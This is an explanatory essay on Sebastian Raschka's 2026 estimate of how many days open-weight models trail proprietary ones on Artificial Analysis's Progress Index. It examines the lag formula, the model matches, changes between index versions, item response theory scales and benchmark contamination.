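# Sebastian Raschka's measurement of how far open-weight models trail the frontier

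## Open-weight models, proprietary models and the gap between them

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how long open-weight language models, which anyone can download, take to match the scores of proprietary models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. For several of the best-known releases since 2024, the lag was roughly two to six months. When he published on 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one was 177 days behind.

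### What a developer publishes with the weights

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its developer fixes the network's structure and then trains it by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, a little at a time, until the network predicts text and carries out tasks well. These numbers, called weights or parameters, hold nearly everything the model has learned. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes its flagship as "3T-class" in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which means it has about three trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, the files take up about 1.5 terabytes.

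An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code used to train it. A proprietary (or closed) model stays on the developer's computers. Customers send it text and receive answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software make the requests.

People who hold the weights can run the model on their own machines, so they don't have to send confidential text to anyone else. They can also train it further on their own data to change how it behaves, and keep it for as long as they like. This is also a risk, because a developer that regrets a release can take down its download page but cannot delete the copies people already have. The developer of a proprietary model, by contrast, can restrict or retire it for every user at once.

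Kimi K3.1 Pro went from closed to open-weight within a fortnight. Moonshot opened it to paying API customers on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November, a promise Willison quoted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Until the release, its users depended on Moonshot as users of a closed model depend on its maker. The company then put the files on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download, which allowed others to deploy the model independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

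Many people call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) reserved that term for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can replicate the work. The OLMo models, which he helped to build, meet that standard. He described a spectrum between open-weight and open-source models, with Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's formal definition and found that none came with the account of its training data that the definition requires.

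Open-weight models also differ in their licences. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the work if they keep the licence notice. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has a custom licence that requires a company selling access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. In its terms for the first three generations of Gemma models, Google reserved a right to restrict use remotely. Lambert remarked that courts have not tested much of this. Raschka's calculation ignores licence terms and counts from the date the weights become public.

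### Who makes the models and who measures them

Most of the open-weight models in this debate come from three Chinese companies: Moonshot, which makes the Kimi series; Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes GLM; and DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases starts in 2023 with Meta's LLaMA and the French company Mistral, but all four of its entries for 2026, which run only to August, are versions of GLM or Kimi. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and office automation, which became the leading American open-weight model two days before Raschka's post.

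The proprietary developers that come up repeatedly are Anthropic, whose Claude models include Opus and Fable, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT series. The distinction between open-weight and proprietary applies to models more than to companies, since OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its strongest models closed.

Raschka, who belongs to neither the open-weight nor the proprietary camp, writes books on how to build language models from scratch and keeps a public gallery of their designs. He took his scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes its own estimates of the same gap on a page titled *Open-weight models*.

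### Benchmarks, indexes and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it possible to compare models. The score is often just the percentage of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt. A single benchmark can mislead badly, and the launch page for Ergo happens to show how. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Amazon (2026) reported 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2 for Ergo, ahead of two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 71. On Terminal-Bench Science, where models do scientific work through a computer's command line, the same page gives GPT-6 Astra 67.9, Opus 5.5 61.2, Kimi 35.7 and Ergo 21.3. A reader of the first result would conclude that open-weight models had overtaken the closed ones. The second has the best of them at little more than half the leader's score. (Amazon chose these tests for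 the launch of its own product and ran most of them itself, though that hardly explains a reversal of this size.)

The usual remedy is a composite index, a single number computed from a model's scores on several benchmarks. The best known is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on current tests. Willison noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on this index when it came out, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. The index therefore ranks Kimi above GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra beat it by 32 points on Terminal-Bench Science. Averaging hides such differences, and how much it hides depends on the choice of tests and their weights.

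An Intelligence Index score from 2024 also does not mean the same thing as an equal score from 2026, because Artificial Analysis replaces the index's tests between versions as models master the old ones. Raschka instead used the firm's Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) serves the same purpose using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing.

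On such a scale, the frontier is the best score that any model of a given kind has reached by a given date. Proprietary and open-weight models each have their own frontier, which stays flat until a release beats the previous best.

### A gap in points and a gap in time

The distance between the two frontiers can be measured in points or in time. The score gap is the difference between the scores of the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model on a given date. The lag is how much earlier a proprietary model reached the open-weight model's score.

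A hypothetical example shows how the score gap and the time lag can diverge. Suppose that the proprietary frontier rises by 2 points a month and reaches 112 on 1 July, when the best open-weight model scores 106. The score gap is 6 points. The proprietary frontier passed 106 on 1 April, so the lag is three months. Now suppose that progress speeds up to 6 points a month and continues at that rate for a year.

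| Date | Frontier's pace | Best proprietary score | Best open-weight score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July, first year | 2 points a month | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 3 months |
| 1 July, second year | 6 points a month | 184 | 178 | 6 points | 1 month |

The open-weight model trails by as many points as before, but its lag has fallen by two thirds because the frontier is rising faster. When the frontier rises steadily, the lag equals the score gap divided by the frontier's pace. If the lag had stayed at three months, the score gap would have grown to 18 points. Open models can therefore be catching up in days but not in points, so interpreting a shrinking lag requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving.

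Raschka measured the lag by searching the record of releases for the day a proprietary model first matched the open-weight model's score. Dividing the score gap by a rate of improvement would not give the lag, because frontier scores rise in steps.

A gap measured in points has meaning only on its own scale. On 1 September 2026, by Mozilla's account, the best open-weight model was three points behind on the Intelligence Index and five points behind on the ECI, and no one could tell from those two figures whether the indexes agreed. A lag measured in days can be compared across indexes. But it doesn't show what the later model can do that the earlier one could not, and the date on which a third model reached some score is little help to someone choosing between two models today.

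### The cryptography announcements

Raschka wrote that "today's cryptography announcements" had made him curious about the gap. He did not name them, but he was evidently referring to two statements issued on 2 December. In the first, the US National Security Agency and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Late that evening, the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued by Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, backed the government's call for a faster move to newer encryption standards. Two days after Raschka's post, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI added that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

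These findings are easy to confuse with four papers Anthropic released on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that those papers posed no immediate danger either. The two companies say the weaknesses disclosed in December are unrelated.

If a closed model can find flaws in the encryption that protects the internet, it matters a lot how soon an open-weight model of equal ability will be free to download. Anthropic and OpenAI touched on this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Raschka's figures bear on it only indirectly, because he compared models that the public can use, and the closed models in question had not been released.

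### Why the size of the gap matters

A company choosing between open and closed models has to weigh the lower price and greater control of an open model against the extra capability of the best closed one. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon says its customers want open weights for the control they give, whether to run a model on their own hardware or to adapt it with their own data. Mozilla's analysts used data on how long tasks take a human expert to estimate where the difference in capability matters. In their simplified estimate, either kind of model could handle tasks of under eight hours and neither could handle tasks of more than twelve, so the choice decided the outcome only in the fairly narrow range between. Models have improved since, so those limits have surely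 moved, but the idea that the choice matters only within a limited range still seems right.

The gap is wider for smaller buyers, whose hardware limits which models they can run. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

Some evidence also suggests that buyers care less about the gap than the attention it gets would imply. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. When asked about obstacles, 17% said the models did not perform well enough, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure.

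For the companies that train the models, the lag in time matters more than the gap in points. A proprietary developer can charge more for an ability while no one else offers it. Once an open-weight model matches that ability, anyone with enough chips and a suitable licence can sell the equivalent for little more than the cost of running it. A three-month lag therefore leaves the developer less time to earn back the cost of training than a one-year lag. Some other companies want open-weight models to catch up. Lambert's list of supporters of open models includes big firms that hope to "commoditize their complements", which means lowering the price of whatever their customers need alongside the firms' main product. Amazon, which has a large cloud-computing business, would fit that description, although it gives its customers' wishes as the reason for Ergo.

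People who worry about dangerous abilities see Raschka's measurement differently. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the cryptographic discoveries by tightening the safeguards around their models, including those already on sale. No one can do that to weights that thousands of strangers have copied, and those strangers can train away many of the developer's safeguards. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to take precautions before publication. Moonshot told reporters that it had cut hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

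In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet shipped to users. Such fixes show a careful reader where the vulnerability is. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce.

Lambert's list of supporters also includes people who fear the opposite outcome, in which a few companies control the most powerful systems and everyone else must trust them. They would welcome a short lag. People who fear misuse would prefer a long one, because it gives defenders time to prepare for what closed models can already do. A general index may be the wrong measure of that time, though. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) found a longer lag in hacking and related skills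 than the three months Raschka measured for the best open-weight model overall.

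## How Raschka measured the lag and what he found

Anyone with the same list of scores and release dates can repeat Raschka's calculation by hand.

### The calculation

For each major open-weight release, Raschka took the day on which the weights became public and the model's score on the Progress Index. He then looked for the first proprietary model available to the public that had an equal or higher score. The lag at release is the number of days between the two dates. As a formula:

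L(m) = w(m) − min { r(p) : S(p) ≥ S(m) }

Here m is the open-weight model, w(m) is the day its weights became public, and S is a model's score. The letter p stands for any publicly available proprietary model, and r(p) is the day it came out. The part after the minus sign, called the reference date below, is the earliest release date among proprietary models that score at least as high as m. If an open-weight model beat every proprietary one, it would have no reference date and the formula would give no answer. None of the open-weight models he discusses did so.

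Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337. The first proprietary model to reach 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

The calculation would not work on the Intelligence Index, because its scores shift when its tests change. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 when the model came out in June. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 62. An open-weight model that scored 63 in September would have beaten Fable 5's September score but not its June score, so its lag would have depended on which score Raschka used. Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index only in October 2026, so nobody could have calculated these lags when the earlier models came out.

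Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how much computation they spend on a task. The Progress Index charts on Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page show each model at its highest-scoring setting. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much per task. A lag based on the highest scores therefore compares what models can do regardless of cost.

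The lag also depends on whether one counts to the day a model became available as a service or the day its weights were published. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the new scale on 27 October, it already listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight model, with the remark "weights not yet released". Moonshot had by then been selling access for four days. Counting to the start of that service would have given a lag of 52 days instead of 64. Counting the same way would cut the lag of the earlier Kimi K3 from 95 days to 84, because Moonshot offered that model as a service from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Raschka's figures measure how long the public waited for a model it could download, while the shorter ones better reflect how fast Moonshot's engineers worked.

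### The five lags and the models behind them

Raschka gives the lag at release for five models, ranging from 64 to 175 days, which he rounds to "roughly 2 to 6 months". He names the matching proprietary model for only two of the five, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo. For each of the other three, subtracting the lag from the date the weights were released gives a day on which OpenAI released a leading model.

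| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | Reference date | Proprietary match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o (inferred) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (inferred) |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (inferred) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (named by Raschka) |
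| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (named by Raschka) |

The arithmetic for the two Claude models is easy to confirm. Artificial Analysis reviewed Fable 5 on 9 June, the day it launched, and Amazon announced Ergo on 1 December, 175 days later. The firm published its review of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

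GPT-4o is a likely match for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, partly because Raschka's chart begins in May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out. The match for DeepSeek-R1 makes sense as well. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early example of a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and R1 was DeepSeek's model of the same kind. (OpenAI released a smaller model, o1-mini, on the same day as o1-preview, so the date is more certain than the name.)

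Other evidence also supports the match between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) dates the release of the weights to 27 July. Ninety-five days earlier, on 23 April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had taken a three-point lead on the Intelligence Index. When Kimi K3 came out, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) called its score on that index comparable to those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 evidently came out before Opus 4.8, since in April the firm was still comparing it with Opus 4.7. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) also conceded that the model trailed Claude Fable 5, so a match with Fable 5 or anything stronger is unlikely. None of these comparisons used the Progress Index, so the match remains an inference, though a fairly safe one.

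Chance is unlikely to explain all three dates. Even if notable proprietary models came out on thirty days of the year, a random date would fall on one of those days about 8% of the time, and three random dates would all do so about once in 1,800 tries.

Raschka also calculated how far behind the leading open-weight models were on the day he wrote, 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the proprietary models with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi was 31 points behind Fable 5.2, and Ergo was 45 points behind.

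### Lag at release and current lag

Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore has two lags, both counted from 1 September. The lag at release ends on 4 November, when the weights came out, and stays at 64 days unless someone revises the scores. The current lag runs to any chosen date. Raschka used 3 December, which gives 93 days.

The current lag grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It grows at that rate even if the proprietary developers release nothing, and a stronger proprietary model doesn't speed it up. If Fable 5.2 had scored 468 instead of 368, Kimi would have been 131 points behind, but the lag would still have been 93 days.

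The lag at release shows how soon open-weight developers reach a level that proprietary models have already reached. The current lag is more useful to people who can use only open-weight models and want to know how dated their best option is. The two are easy to confuse. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi had reached the earlier model's level "within 93 days" and that Ergo had done the same after 177. The correct figures, the lags at release, are 64 and 175. The error hardly matters for Ergo, which was two days old, but it makes Kimi's catch-up time 45% too long.

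The choice of measure also affects comparisons between open-weight models. Ergo was 111 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro by lag at release, but 84 days further behind by current lag. The 27-day difference is the time between the two models' releases. Current lag is the fairer measure for comparing two models on the same day.

Because the current lag climbs between releases, its average is always higher than the lag at release. Suppose that every record-setting open-weight model starts L days behind and holds the record for T days. After x days, the current lag is L + x. It rises in a straight line from L to L + T, so its average is the midpoint:

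average current lag = L + T/2

If L = 64, as for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and T = 100, the current lag starts at 64 days, reaches 164 just before the next record, and averages 114. Kimi's lag would reach 164 days on 12 February 2027 if no better open-weight model had come out by then. If the next one also started 64 days behind, the current lag would fall back to 64 and climb again, in a sawtooth pattern. The current lag can therefore be anything from 64 to 164 days, depending on when someone checks, even though open-weight models in this example keep pace exactly with proprietary ones.

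The 100-day figure is invented, although exactly 100 days passed between the release of Kimi K3's weights and the release of K3.1 Pro's. Kimi K3 may not have held the record for that whole time. By late October, Artificial Analysis ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 highest among released open-weight models, at least on its Intelligence Index.

In practice, records last for unequal periods, which raises the average further because longer periods cover more days and reach higher lags. If one record lasts 50 days and the next 150, they still last 100 days on average. The current lag averages 89 days during the first and 139 during the second, so it averages 126.5 days over the whole period, compared with 114 if both records lasted 100 days. If L is the same each time, the average is L + ΣT²/(2ΣT), where Σ means the sum over all the records.

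Developers can also lower the average current lag by publishing more often. Models that start 89 days behind but hold the record for only 50 days have an average current lag of 114 days, the same as models that start 64 days behind and hold it for 100.

### How a few points can move a lag by months

The best proprietary score rises in steps, so a small change in an open-weight model's score can shift its lag by months or have no effect. Ergo's score of 323 matches it with Fable 5, and Kimi's 337 matches it with Fable 5.1. This 14-point difference in score puts their reference dates 84 days apart, which accounts for the entire three-month gap Raschka found between the American and Chinese leaders.

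The two matches narrow down where the step lies. Fable 5 must have scored at least 323 to be Ergo's match, and less than 337, or it would have been Kimi's match too. Suppose it scored 330 and Fable 5.1 had the next higher score. Ergo could then have scored seven points more on its release day and still lagged by 175 days. An eighth point would have made Fable 5.1 its match and reduced the lag to 91 days.

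The real drop may be more gradual. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between the two Fable models, and in September Artificial Analysis scored it at 63 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 62 and 66 for the Fable models. If the order is the same on the Progress Index, an open-weight model that scored just above Fable 5 would match Opus 5, and its lag would fall by less than 84 days.

An estimated score also has some error. An error of a point or two could change the lag by weeks for a model close to a step, but would not change it for a model in the middle of a long flat stretch. Two lags given in days can therefore look equally precise even though one is much less reliable.

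Raschka's rule also favours the open-weight model. If its score falls between two proprietary records, it gets the date of the higher one, which it has not equalled. Raschka calls Kimi K3.1 Pro "on par" with Fable 5.1, so their scores are probably close. But if Fable 5.1 had scored 340, Kimi would match it under Raschka's rule despite being three points short.

A stricter rule would count from the latest proprietary record that the open-weight model had equalled or beaten. In this example, that record might be from Opus 5 or another summer release. If it was Fable 5's, the earliest possibility, Kimi's lag at release would be 148 days. If Fable 5.1 scored exactly 337, both rules would give 64 days. The rules differ only because proprietary scores rise in steps rather than smoothly. This difference is a reason to treat Raschka's lags as the low end of a range.

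### Looking backward and looking forward

Raschka measured each lag backward, from an open-weight model to the first proprietary model that reached its level. A forward measurement would count the days from a proprietary model's record until an open-weight model equals it. By 3 December, no open-weight model had equaled Fable 5.2's score of 368, and the best had scored 337. A backward measurement leaves out this wait because it had not yet ended.

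Leaving out the records that open-weight models haven't yet matched can make catching up look faster than it is. Suppose open-weight models have matched six of ten proprietary records, after 90 days on average, and the other four have stood for 200 days so far. The average wait for all ten must be more than 134 days, even if open-weight models match the remaining four tomorrow. Statisticians call the unfinished waits "right-censored" and have standard methods for including them, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

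The current lag partly avoids this problem. If every open-weight developer stopped publishing, the five lags at release would never change, but the current lag would keep growing. It still wouldn't show how long an open-weight model would need to reach 368. Adding 64 days to the release date of Fable 5.2 wouldn't reliably predict this either, because it assumes the next open-weight model will do as well as the last. A model with a 64-day lag may also score below the proprietary model that Raschka's rule matches it to.

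The five lags do not establish a trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024. The next three models, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, were 130, 95 and 64 days behind, so the lag fell steadily among them but ended close to where it had been in 2024. Ergo, the newest of the five, has the longest lag, but it doesn't really belong in the same series because it was never the best open-weight model. When Amazon released Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a higher score.

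The five releases also leave an eighteen-month gap between R1 and Kimi K3, during which OpenAI published gpt-oss. Raschka selected "major" releases and claimed no trend from them. This selection probably makes the lags shorter than those of a typical open-weight release, since a release counts as major partly because it comes close to the best proprietary models. A proper test for a trend would apply his rule to every open-weight model that set a record and calculate the current lag for each day from 2024 onward. Even then, a change of a few days a year would be hard to detect, because a single step in the proprietary scores can move the result by 84 days.

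## The scale behind the scores

Raschka passed over the Intelligence Index because its tests change between versions. Those changes have been frequent and large.

### Nine versions in a year

The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* runs from version 1.0, in January 2024, to version 5.0.1, in November 2026. It names no tests for the versions before 2.1. The main changes since then were these:

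| Version | In use | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5 to 6 August 2025 | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and IFBench (following instructions) joined; MATH-500 and AIME 2024 left |
| 2.2 | 6 August to 1 September 2025 | A test of reasoning over long documents joined |
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work) and τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) joined |
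| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) and CritPt (physics) joined; MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 left |
| 4.1 and 4.1.1 | June to September 2026 | Newer tests of the same kind replaced three old ones; IFBench left |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase (business projects) and GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) joined with a quarter of the total weight; GPQA Diamond left |
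| 4.3 to 4.3.2 | September to October 2026 | AutomationBench-AA replaced the customer-service test; Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced 2.1 |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | Since October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science joined with 30% of the weight; HLE-Diamond replaced Humanity's Last Exam; three other tests left |

Nine of these versions date from 2026, including four from September. Every test in the current November index was either added after January 2026 or revised since then, so no test from the January index remains unchanged.

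The usual reason for dropping a test is saturation, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5.2 almost 97% on AIME 2025 by the time version 4.0 dropped both tests, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. A test can also change while keeping its name. In September, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for programs in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 60 seconds to 300, so slow but correct code no longer counted as a failure.

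These changes make it easy to draw a wrong conclusion from two correct scores. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60. On 17 June, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* listed scores for version 4.1, where Claude Fable 5 also had 60, down from 64.9 at launch. Anyone comparing the two lists would have thought the models equal. The top score on the index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, as the pseudonymous blogger datamager pointed out, even though OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in that time.

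Using one fixed version for every model would prevent this, but today's tests are far too hard for old models. Yaroslavvb did it with version 4.1 and warned that the models from 2023 scored so low that their order was noisy. Every model would also have to be tested on the chosen version, and on 2 November only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a total for version 5.0. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* instead set the best result of each era to 100 and scored the other models relative to it. This works for comparing models of the same era, but a score of 100 in one era represents very different abilities from a score of 100 in the next.

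### What Artificial Analysis says about the Progress Index

Artificial Analysis promised "one continuous scale" in the article that launched its Progress Index, and its trends page calls the index an item response theory estimate of general capability across the firm's evaluations. Neither document gives the equation, lists the evaluations used, explains what fixes the scale's zero and unit, or includes a margin of error for any score. An outsider can check Raschka's dates but would need more than these two documents to check Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337.

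Epoch AI's ECI uses the same kind of method, and its documentation is detailed enough to show how such a scale works. Artificial Analysis may do some things differently.

### How item response theory works

If one class sits an easy exam and another sits a hard one, nobody can compare their percentages directly. Item response theory gets round this by estimating the ability of the people and the difficulty of the exams together. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

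expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. Epoch illustrates this with two equally difficult benchmarks. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

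An example shows why saturated tests are of so little use. It applies Epoch's formula to two real capabilities from the Progress Index, 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, with a made-up slope of 0.05 and three made-up difficulties.

| Difficulty of the test | Expected score at 337 | Expected score at 368 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 1 percentage point |
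| 340 | 46% | 80% | 34 percentage points |
| 500 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.1 percentage points |

The difference between the two models' scores is obvious on the middle test. On the easy test it is only one question in a hundred, so one lucky answer would raise the weaker model's estimated capability by 31 points, to the stronger model's level. On the middle test, one lucky answer would raise it by less than one point. A test that is much too hard is just as uninformative as one that is too easy. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

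The method estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took several tests. Suppose an old model took only an old test and scored 50%, while a new model took only a new test and also scored 50%. A third model, released between them, took both and scored 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. If both slopes are 0.05, the third model must be about 28 points above the difficulty of the old test and about 28 points below that of the new one. The new test is then about 55 points harder than the old one. Because the old and new models each scored 50% on their own tests, the new model is also about 55 points more capable, though they never took the same test. With real data, a computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to find the values that best reproduce the whole table of results.

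*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out this approach for AI models, and the ECI applies it. The method requires no assumptions about how capability grows over time or with the computing power used in training. Epoch AI, which did the work with researchers from Google DeepMind, called it "just an early attempt".

The units on such a scale are arbitrary, so whoever builds it has to choose them. The expected scores stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, though an earlier version of its scale had GPT-5 at 2.7. Datamager, who built a similar index from Artificial Analysis's published results, put OpenAI's o1 at 1200. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 on the Progress Index therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 150 on the ECI. The choice of units doesn't affect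 Raschka's lags, because changing the units doesn't change any dates.

### Thin links and leaked questions

In the invented example, a single model linked the old test to the new one. Real indexes have more links, but fewer than one would like. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the ECI with tests for people, which may draw on hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of test-takers. The ECI covers about 200 models and treats each of its roughly 50 benchmarks as a single question, and the typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. Psychologists who use overlapping tests to put schoolchildren of different ages on one scale have far better data, but their choice of method can still make the children's progress seem to speed up or stall.

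In a passage Lewis quotes, the Rosetta Stone paper uses its model to estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people had felt that the earlier step was larger. The paper's explanations for this mismatch include the sparse data on early models.

Artificial Analysis runs its tests itself, so its table should have fewer missing scores. But it has retired MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and several other tests from its active reporting, so Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Fable 5.2 presumably have to be linked through models released between them. An error in this link would shift all the older models up or down relative to all the newer ones. That would distort a chart of progress since 2024 but should have little effect on Raschka's lags, because each lag compares models released at most six months apart, which were probably run on many of the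 same tests.

Leaked questions are harder to rule out. If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can score well from memory. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses benchmarks to estimate how fast AI gets cheaper at constant quality, and examines how contamination affects the capability scale this requires. Zhu fitted the scale to 4,605 scores for 782 models, using ten "anchor" benchmarks to link older tests to newer ones. Nine of the anchors could be checked for contamination. On six of those, models from different release periods scored differently despite having the same estimated capability, as one would expect if some had trained on the questions.

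Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order). But the distances between models changed, and so did the estimated fall in prices. Zhu had three ways of handling measurement error. With two of them, the estimated annual fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 and 0.51, because the part that came from rising capability had roughly halved. With the third, which had produced Zhu's main estimate of 0.51 a year (about 40%), the estimated fall shrank by 0.17, with a margin of error wide enough to include no change.

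This is mostly good news for Raschka, who used the order of the scores and not the distances between them. But even a correlation of 0.998, if it covers all 782 models, is compatible with a typical shift of about 14 places per model. Most such shifts would not affect a lag, but one that moved Fable 5 from just above Ergo to just below it would.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

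Lewis argues more broadly that no chart of AI capability has a good vertical axis. A good one would be an interval scale, on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores don't form such a scale. If one person gets six out of ten on a maths quiz and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say 50% better.

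Item response theory turns percentages into capabilities on an open-ended scale, but Lewis replies that the distances on that scale come from the curve that someone chose to fit. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% takes two. Other curves would give other distances, and the data barely distinguish between them. Lewis notes that when the Rosetta Stone researchers replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, the two explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores.

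Lewis concedes that this choice makes little difference to the overall picture. The models' ranks correlate with their ECI scores at about 0.97. The more serious worry is that the method assumes every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, only shifted or stretched. There is no strong reason to believe this, and without the assumption, the results determine only the order of the models.

In one of Lewis's examples, the ECI seems to rise faster from 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models. Researchers also began to publish many more tests of reasoning, and the benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The acceleration might therefore be partly a product of the new tests. The evidence is far from conclusive, as Lewis says, but the possibility matters for interpreting a shrinking lag. That requires knowing the frontier's pace,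 which depends on the distances between scores.

Lewis seems to be right about distances. Ergo's score gap was 45 points and Kimi's was 31, but that doesn't mean Ergo's shortfall in ability was nearly one and a half times Kimi's.

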